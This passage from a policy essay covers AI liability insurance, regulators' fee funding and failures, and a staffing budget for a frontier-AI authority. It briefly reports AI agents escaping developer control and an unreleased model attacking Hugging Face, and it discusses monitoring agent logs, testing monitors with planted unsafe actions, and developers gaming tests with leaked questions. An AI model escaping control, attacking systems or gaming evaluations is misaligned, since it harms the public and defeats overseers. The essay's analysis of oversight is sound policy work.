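A law that immediately required $20 billion of cover would therefore amount to a ban, since OpenAI appears to have less than 2% of that. Legislators could start lower and raise the amount as the market grows. In a talk advertised by Harvard College (2026), Weil planned to describe insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, whom Allen quotes, think worries about insuring AI will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some claims and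 a specialist market will develop. They may well be right about ordinary business losses, but no policy on sale today comes close to covering a catastrophe.

The insurance market will also depend on the liability rules. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance probably won't make developers pay for the harm they cause unless the law makes them liable for it. A developer with legal immunity would have little reason to buy liability insurance, however dangerous its models were.

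### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Supporters of compulsory insurance hope insurers will act as private regulators. An insurer profits when its customers have fewer accidents, so it has a reason to inspect them, demand precautions and charge careless customers more. A post by the Institute for Law & AI cites car insurance, where insurers have paid for safety training and monitored driving while deaths per mile fell over the 20th century. American car insurers also fund an institute whose crash tests have influenced vehicle design. Insurers deserve some of the credit for the fall in deaths, but so do seat-belt laws and better roads, and insurers had millions of accidents to learn from.

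Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, and its record is worse. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) concludes that insurers did little to reduce their customers' exposure to attacks. Companies kept most incidents secret, so insurers didn't know how often attacks happened. Insurers judged customers mainly by long questionnaires, which often didn't show whether a safeguard was set up properly. They based most premiums on revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security might not pay a lower premium. Insurers that wanted to inspect more closely risked losing customers to less demanding rivals. They didn't foresee the jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, so they had to double or triple many premiums.

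A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, gives a much more positive account, in which insurers demand security controls and charge lower premiums to customers with good ones. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that many insurers require such controls, but dispute whether insurers know which ones work or whether customers use them properly. The post covers only what insurers ask for, which is weaker evidence than a fall in successful attacks would be.

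Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still, because there are few reported incidents and no agreement on which safeguards work. Trout is more hopeful about insurance for catastrophic risks, but only if the mandate is carefully designed. He wants the major developers to share one specialist insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. It would not have to compete by asking fewer questions, and it could study a handful of companies closely. He would not let developers satisfy the mandate with a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers.

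The amount an insurer could lose affects how closely it will examine a developer. Suppose a $1 million audit halves a 0.1% annual chance that a policy pays out in full. The audit saves the insurer $10 million in expected claims on a $20 billion policy, but only $25,000 on AIUC's largest policy, which is $50 million. An insurer would pay for a thorough audit of a frontier developer only if it had far more money at risk than insurers do now.

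An insurer with billions at stake would also have a stronger reason to be strict than an auditor who wants repeat business from the developer. According to Allen, Weil compares auditors whom developers choose and pay to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could shop for a favorable rating. Allen thinks licensing would limit the problem. His paper received funding from Fathom, which promotes licensed auditors, but he is probably right that an insurer could use both an auditor's report and its own judgment.

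### Objections

*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) replies to Kevin Frazier, an AI law fellow at the University of Texas, who argues that separate state liability rules would discourage innovation and hurt small developers most. The concern about small companies is reasonable, since a startup may find even a modest premium hard to afford. The Future of Life Institute's model bill mostly avoids the problem by covering only developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations in a training run, and by exempting universities and companies that only use somebody else's model. For developers above that threshold, the cost is partly intended, because a company that could not afford to pay for the harm it expected to cause would be relying on its victims to subsidize it.

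In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) warns that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect if it raises their insurance costs by more than the extra safety is worth. Customers could pay for a developer's liability insurance through higher prices, even when their own health insurance would have covered an injury more cheaply. This is a good argument against applying strict liability to every small loss. It is weaker for catastrophes, because many victims would never have used the product, and Trout notes that existing policies almost always exclude losses from events such as the failure of critical infrastructure.

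Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder case for strict liability. Under the model bill, a developer that released a model's weights would be strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that the model or a modified version of it caused within five years. The developer could not monitor users, stop a criminal from removing the safeguards or recall the model, and few insurers would cover it on those terms. The rule could therefore end the release of the most capable open models by companies that a state can sue, while foreign developers with no assets there kept releasing theirs. But the developer chooses to give up control, and strict liability would make it weigh the risk before making a decision it can't reverse. The fairest version would probably apply only to models whose tests had shown a serious danger, so that researchers and startups could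 use less capable ones freely.

Liability also can't make a developer pay for all the harm it indirectly causes. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that courts could not sensibly hold a developer liable for harm that occurs because its progress pushed rivals to hurry. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would use lawsuits mainly to fill gaps until there is proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, answers that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers create risks for other people. He is right about the problem, but liability addresses it only to the extent that a developer or its insurer can pay.

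For the remainder, Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. In the example with $20 billion of private cover, the fee would be the missing $60 million a year. Unlike punitive damages, the government could charge it before any accident. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risk under a scoring system designed to reward honest answers. But if their estimates ranged from 0.01% to 1%, the fee could be between $6 million and $600 million. And if the danger were human extinction, nobody would be left to compensate, so a government that believed the higher estimate should block the model instead of charging for it.

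## How other regulated industries pay for inspection, and a worked budget for AI

A government needs examiners who can judge how dangerous a model is before it can charge the developer for the risks or block the model. The United States already pays for similar examiners in other industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) supervises reactors, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new drug. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft.

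| | NRC | FDA drug review | PCAOB | FAA aviation safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $971.5 million (2026) | $1.76 billion spent (2025) | $362.1 million (2026) | Roughly $1.8 billion |
| Staff | 1,582 doing direct work | 5,153 full-time equivalents | 817 by the end of 2026 | Roughly 7,500 |
| What they cover | 95 power reactors, plus fuel plants and users of radioactive material | The equivalent of 119 full applications, and about 5,500 approved products | 1,444 audit firms | Airlines, aircraft makers, repair shops and pilots |
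| Share industry pays | 84% | 77% | Nearly all | Mostly taxes on tickets, freight and fuel |
| Cost per person | $499,000 | $341,000 | $443,000 | About $240,000 |
| Known failure | Corroded reactor at Davis-Besse | Vioxx | KPMG's use of stolen inspection plans | Boeing 737 MAX |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's figures come from its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), the drug figures from the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, and the accounting board's budget and staff from the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget*. The number of audit firms comes from CAalley, a website for accountants. The FAA's figures are approximate and leave out air traffic control.

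The cost per person covers offices, computers and administration as well as pay. The NRC's figure is the highest partly because it spreads the cost of support staff over only the employees who do direct work, while the other three include support staff in the headcount.

### How the fees work

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally charges license applicants $337 for every hour its staff spend on an application, and it bills inspections at the same rate. These hourly charges bring in less than a quarter of the fees the NRC has to collect. The rest comes from annual fees, including about $5.6 million for each operating reactor. Hourly billing also gives companies a reason to answer the NRC's questions quickly, because they pay for the extra time if they are slow. Companies with advanced reactor designs pay only $154 an hour, and taxpayers cover the difference.

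A drug company will pay $4.6 million in the 2027 fiscal year to have the FDA review an application with clinical data, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. But the FDA aims to collect 80% of its drug fees from products already on the market, so a year with few applications doesn't leave it short of money. In 2025 it collected fees on the equivalent of 68 full applications and no fees on another 51, mostly because they were for rare diseases or came from small businesses applying for the first time. Congress also keeps the fees from simply replacing taxes by letting the FDA collect them only if it spends a minimum amount of tax money on drug review. In 2025 the minimum was $288 million, and the FDA spent $399 million.

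The PCAOB gets nearly all of its budget from a levy on the listed companies and brokers whose accounts audit firms check, so it doesn't depend on money from the firms it punishes. A similar levy for AI would charge the businesses that buy frontier models. Collecting from a handful of developers would be much simpler, though, and the developers would probably pass the cost on to those businesses anyway.

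Aircraft makers pay the FAA nothing for certifying a new airliner. Passengers pay for most of its work through the tax on their tickets.

### Fees and politics

The PCAOB's recent experience is discouraging for supporters of industry fees, who hope such funding will free a regulator from yearly fights over its budget. The PCAOB takes no tax money, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve its budget and levy each year, according to the *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (SEC, 2026). The budget the SEC approved in January was 9.4% smaller than the one before, and it cut the chair's salary by 52% and other board members' by 42%. SEC chair Paul Atkins called the move "a crucial check" on the board's authority over audit firms, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget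 for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the board has since approved its next budget, of $350 million. The SEC must approve that too. The White House budget office also applies the government's automatic spending cuts to the levy, so the PCAOB has to hold back $20.6 million this year.

The board also completed fewer enforcement actions, 37 in 2025 compared with 51 in 2024, and its penalties in auditing cases halved to $17.6 million, according to Accounting Today's *SEC and PCAOB enforcement falls sharply*. Those penalties were less than 5% of the board's spending, so they could not have funded it.

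The nuclear industry pays most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) budget, but the agency still lost staff. It budgeted for about 121 fewer people doing direct work in 2026, mainly because employees had accepted the Trump administration's resignation offer or left for other reasons. An executive order has led the NRC to cap what it charges for reviewing an application. Once a review reaches the cap, the NRC can't bill the applicant for more time, which gives its managers a reason to finish the review.

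An AI law could set the fee by formula and let the authority spend the money without yearly approval. But whoever appoints the authority's leaders could choose people who would spend less of the money or avoid awkward cases.

### What the inspectors missed

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every nuclear plant, usually at least two. They work there full-time, can go almost anywhere without notice, and leave the plant after several years so that they don't become too friendly with the staff. This is the closest precedent for placing government examiners inside AI companies, and it has worked well enough that few people propose ending it.

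But resident inspectors were at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio during the years when leaking acid ate a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid. When workers found the hole in March 2002, only a thin steel lining was holding in the pressure. The NRC had known that plants of this type might have leaking cracks and had wanted them inspected by the end of 2001, but it let Davis-Besse keep running until February 2002. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the NRC had done this largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. An examiner at an AI company would face the same pressure to avoid a costly delay if a safety problem turned up the week before a launch worth billions of dollars.

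The FDA has a different problem because, in return for the fees, it promises to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline. The deadline is usually ten months after an initial check for a standard drug and six for a priority one. The agency and the industry negotiate these goals every five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs*, and the next agreement is due in Congress by January 15, 2027. It is odd for companies to help write their regulator's performance targets, although the public can comment on them.

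Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline were several times as likely to have serious safety problems later as drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. The deadlines haven't turned reviews into a formality, since the FDA approved only 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones from 2024 in the first round of review.

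The restrictions on how the FDA could spend the fees may have done more harm than the deadlines. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. When Vioxx went on sale, the law let the FDA spend companies' fees on reviewing new drugs but not on monitoring them after approval. Congress has since removed that restriction. A fee that paid only for testing AI models before release would repeat the mistake, because developers change their models after release and users find new uses for them.

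The PCAOB reviewed more than 880 audits in 2025, a small share of the total, so its inspections deter bad work only if auditors can't guess which ones it will inspect. Former PCAOB employees who had joined KPMG obtained lists of the audits due for inspection, some of them from a serving PCAOB employee who wanted a job at the firm. KPMG staff altered their past work before the inspectors arrived. The firm paid a $50 million penalty, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). A developer that trained its model on leaked test questions would be much harder to catch than an auditor who altered a file.

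Inspection results are hard to interpret even when no one cheats. The largest audit firms' results improved so much in the 2025 inspections that CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) asked whether they were believable. The results alone can't show whether the auditors got better or the inspectors became more lenient. An AI authority would need a measure that its own staff didn't produce, such as the number of incidents outsiders discovered first.

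The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorizes manufacturers' employees to approve much of the work on its behalf. By the time of the 737 MAX crashes, a little over 40 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 such employees at Boeing. The two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software pushed the plane's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

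The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report described how the delegation had failed. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, a delay that Boeing had judged could be catastrophic. Some of the employees who were supposed to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that anyone had told the agency. When Boeing surveyed the employees in that role in 2016, 39% of those who answered had perceived possible undue pressure. The FAA also made a mistake after the first crash by letting the plane keep flying with new instructions for pilots, even though it estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it.

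Any AI authority will have to rely on developers' own tests in much the same way, since it can't repeat them all. It should repeat some without warning, and engineers should be able to report a worrying result to it without asking their managers.

### Whether more inspections help

The economists who changed how Gujarat paid its pollution auditors also worked with the same state regulator to test whether more inspections would reduce pollution. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Esther Duflo and her co-authors, describes the experiment, which covered 960 industrial plants. The economists doubled the inspection rate for about half the plants and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random.

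The plants with extra visits complied only slightly more often. Inspectors found more violations, but few were extreme, and the regulator reserved severe punishments, such as closing a plant, for extreme polluters. Most of the extra visits therefore led to no severe punishment.

The regulator had been choosing its targets quite well. It visited about half the plants less than once a year, while it might visit those it expected to be the dirtiest ten times. Duflo and her co-authors estimated that the visits the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. They also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, so better information could have improved its choices.

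There are only a few frontier developers, so an AI authority would visit all of them. It would still have to choose what to examine at each one, because a developer may have hundreds of internal models and billions of logged actions. The experiment is a good reason not to spend the whole budget on examiners. Incident reports and central tests would help examiners decide where to look, and lawyers would enforce the rules when examiners found problems.

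### A budget for eight developers

Suppose a new American authority supervises eight frontier developers. It assigns eight examiners to each, or 64 in all. Another 60 technical staff design and run tests at headquarters, 20 investigators deal with incidents, and 40 lawyers write orders and take companies to court. The total is 184 people, compared with 72 in the two teams closest to this work at the European AI Office.

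Eight examiners per company would have about 11,800 hours a year between them, at the NRC's average of 1,481 productive hours each. Reading 100,000 agent actions to check one claim about a developer's monitoring, as in the earlier example, would take 3,300 of those hours, more than a quarter of the total.

The other regulators' costs per person are realistic figures to use here. The NRC's $499,000 fits best because it covers accountants, recruiters and other support staff, whom the 184 people don't include. The low estimate uses the FDA's $341,000, on the assumption that a larger department provides some of that support. The high estimate uses $1 million each for the 60 technical staff and the NRC's figure for the other 124 people.

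| Annual cost | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 184 staff | $62.7 million | $91.8 million | $121.9 million |
| Model evaluations | $4.8 million | $14.4 million | $32.0 million |
| Incident investigations | $2.0 million | $8.0 million | $20.0 million |
| Litigation, apart from staff | $2.0 million | $10.0 million | $30.0 million |
| **Total** | **$71.5 million** | **$124.2 million** | **$203.9 million** |
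| Average per developer | $8.9 million | $15.5 million | $25.5 million |
| Share of $160 billion in revenue | 0.04% | 0.08% | 0.13% |
| Share of $40 billion in revenue | 0.18% | 0.31% | 0.51% |

The table uses the prices that Brundage and colleagues gave for outside audits to estimate the cost of evaluations. The low estimate pays for 16 evaluations at $300,000 each, the middle one for 24 at $600,000 and the high one for 32 at $1 million. This money would go to contractors and computing, in addition to the cost of the authority's own staff.

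The three estimates assume five, 20 and 50 incident investigations a year, each using $400,000 of computing, the same amount as METR's investigation at OpenAI. Fifty is reasonable because OpenAI alone has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. At that rate, the 20 investigators could together spend almost 600 hours on each case.

The litigation figures are the weakest because no source closely supports their assumptions. They assume two cases a year at $1 million, four at $2.5 million or six at $5 million for expert witnesses, computing and document handling.

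The revenue figures are also assumptions. Eight developers with annual revenue of $20 billion each, like the company in earlier examples, would take in $160 billion a year, and eight averaging $5 billion would take in $40 billion. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so legislators would have to decide whether that revenue counts.

The middle total is about 11 times the budget of CAISI, the federal testing body, and somewhat more than the $100 million that Representative Obernolte thinks CAISI needs. It is about an eighth of what the NRC costs.

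The cost of testing is the estimate most likely to be wrong. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that cheap tests can miss what a model can do. If a thorough evaluation cost $5 million instead of $600,000, the middle total would rise to about $230 million, which is still only 0.14% of $160 billion.

### How to split the bill

A flat fee of $15.5 million would be 0.08% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 billion, but 3.1% for one with $500 million. If every developer paid the same share of its revenue, the larger one would still pay $15.5 million and the smaller one would pay about $390,000. The smaller company's eight examiners would cost about $4 million, so its larger rivals would pay for most of its supervision. They would object, but they would also benefit, because a disaster at any developer would hurt the whole industry.

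Charging for each new model, as the FDA charges for each new drug, would cover most of the middle budget. At the FDA's fee of $4.6 million each, 24 models would bring in about $110 million. However, developers could avoid the fee by releasing fewer models and using more of them internally, and an unreleased model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. An annual fee based on revenue, perhaps with a minimum based on how much computing a developer uses for training, would be harder to avoid and wouldn't give developers a reason to keep models unreleased.

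### What compliance costs developers

The authority's budget excludes what developers would spend on reports, audits and answering examiners' questions. Existing estimates of these costs are rough, and most come from people who support or oppose the law.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked several language models in 2025 how much work New York's RAISE Act would create. Their estimates ranged from about 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in later years. At $200 an hour, the first year would cost between $210,000 and $560,000. That is at most 0.11% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, but between 4% and 11% for a startup with $5 million. The act's main duties apply only to large developers, so the startup wouldn't have to pay. Language models' guesses are weak evidence, and New York has since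 amended the act.

The European estimates are better documented but concern products such as hiring software. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, found that a company without a quality management system would need €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the AI Act, used the study to argue that a business with a turnover of €10 million could face costs of up to €400,000. Researchers who worked on the study replied that many companies already had such a system and wouldn't have to pay for it again.

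Small companies pay more for financial audits relative to their revenue. After Congress tightened the rules in 2002, the Government Accountability Office found that the smallest listed companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue in 2004, while the largest paid 13 cents. Frontier AI audits would follow the same pattern, because examining a model takes roughly the same amount of work however many customers it has.

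Delay could cost a large developer far more than fees or paperwork. If a new model will bring in $5 billion a year, waiting two extra weeks for the authority to finish its tests means about $190 million in lost sales, which is more than the middle budget for supervising all eight developers. Drug companies accepted fees in 1992 in return for faster reviews, and large AI developers might do the same. The authority would then have to resist deadlines that left its staff too little time to reject a model.

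Small developers need help paying for reviews, but they should still be reviewed, because a startup whose model is as capable as OpenAI's is as dangerous as OpenAI in most of the ways that matter. The FDA's fee waiver for a small business's first application and the NRC's reduced hourly rate are both good examples to follow, since they lower the price of a review without removing it.

### Finding the people

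The budget assumes that 184 suitable people would take the jobs. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety testing of frontier AI, and the authority would want 124 examiners and technical staff. The authority needs the work of METR, Apollo and the British institute, and hiring all 124 from them would ruin those organizations.

The FDA's recent experience supports the objection and suggests that an authority can lose staff even when it has plenty of money. The administration announced about 3,500 job cuts at the agency in 2025. That year, the FDA's main drug center had filled only one of four reviewer posts funded by a special fee adjustment for extra workload. The FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan* projects that payroll paid from drug fees will fall from $972 million in 2025 to $910 million in 2026, while unspent fees grow from $414 million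 to about $600 million.

But not all the posts require a machine learning researcher. The lawyers and many of the investigators could come from other agencies. Half of each examining team could be accountants, security specialists or former inspectors from other industries, who can tell whether a company follows its own rules. That leaves about 90 posts that require rare skills, which is still a lot.

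Higher pay would attract some of them. Until this year's cuts, the PCAOB paid its chair $672,676 and its other board members $546,891, partly to recruit people from private accounting. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move* reports personnel costs of $272.9 million, which is about $334,000 for each of the PCAOB's 817 staff. The PCAOB can pay this much because Congress set it up as a private nonprofit outside the civil service pay scale. Budgeting $1 million instead of $499,000 for each of the AI authority's 60 technical staff would add $30 million a year, or 0.02% of $160 billion. This wouldn't match the best offers from AI companies, but the British institute has recruited people who gave up much more than that. However, salaries can be cut, as they were at the PCAOB, and specialists who move for good pay may leave if a new chair halves it.

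Secondments are quicker, because American law already lets agencies borrow staff from universities and some nonprofits. A professor who would never join the authority permanently might spend two years there. Staff borrowed from the developers would bring the most current knowledge but also the worst conflicts of interest. Somebody on leave from Google could help design a general test for hacking ability but should not examine Google or its rivals. After what happened at KPMG, the authority would also need to bar its examiners for a year or two from taking jobs at companies they had inspected, which would make the posts harder to fill.

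Regulators could also share their tests. If the American, British and European authorities each evaluated the same 24 models at $600,000 per model, they would spend $43.2 million and need three teams. One shared set of evaluations would cost $14.4 million. Each government would probably still want its own classified tests, and June's restrictions on Anthropic's models showed that Washington can suddenly cut off foreign testers. Sharing should be easier for routine tests than for tests of the most dangerous abilities, where experts are scarcest.

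AI-assisted review could save the most labor. Suppose an AI model reads the 100,000 agent actions and flags 2,000 as suspicious. Examiners then read those and a random 3,000 of the rest. At two minutes per action, this takes them about 167 hours, compared with 3,300 hours to read all 100,000.

This saving makes the result less certain. Even if the 3,000 random actions were all safe, up to 100 of the 98,000 actions the model passed could still be unsafe, at the usual 95% confidence level. Only 20 of the 100,000 actions in the earlier example were unsafe, so the model could have missed nearly all of them without the examiners knowing. A better check is to hide known unsafe actions in the logs and count how many the model flags, much as the auditors in that example tested the developer's monitor.

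These measures would help, but the authority still wouldn't be able to hire 184 good people in its first year. It could start by overseeing the five most capable developers with 40 examiners, 30 technical staff, 20 investigators and 20 lawyers. At the NRC's cost per person, those 110 people would cost about $55 million a year.
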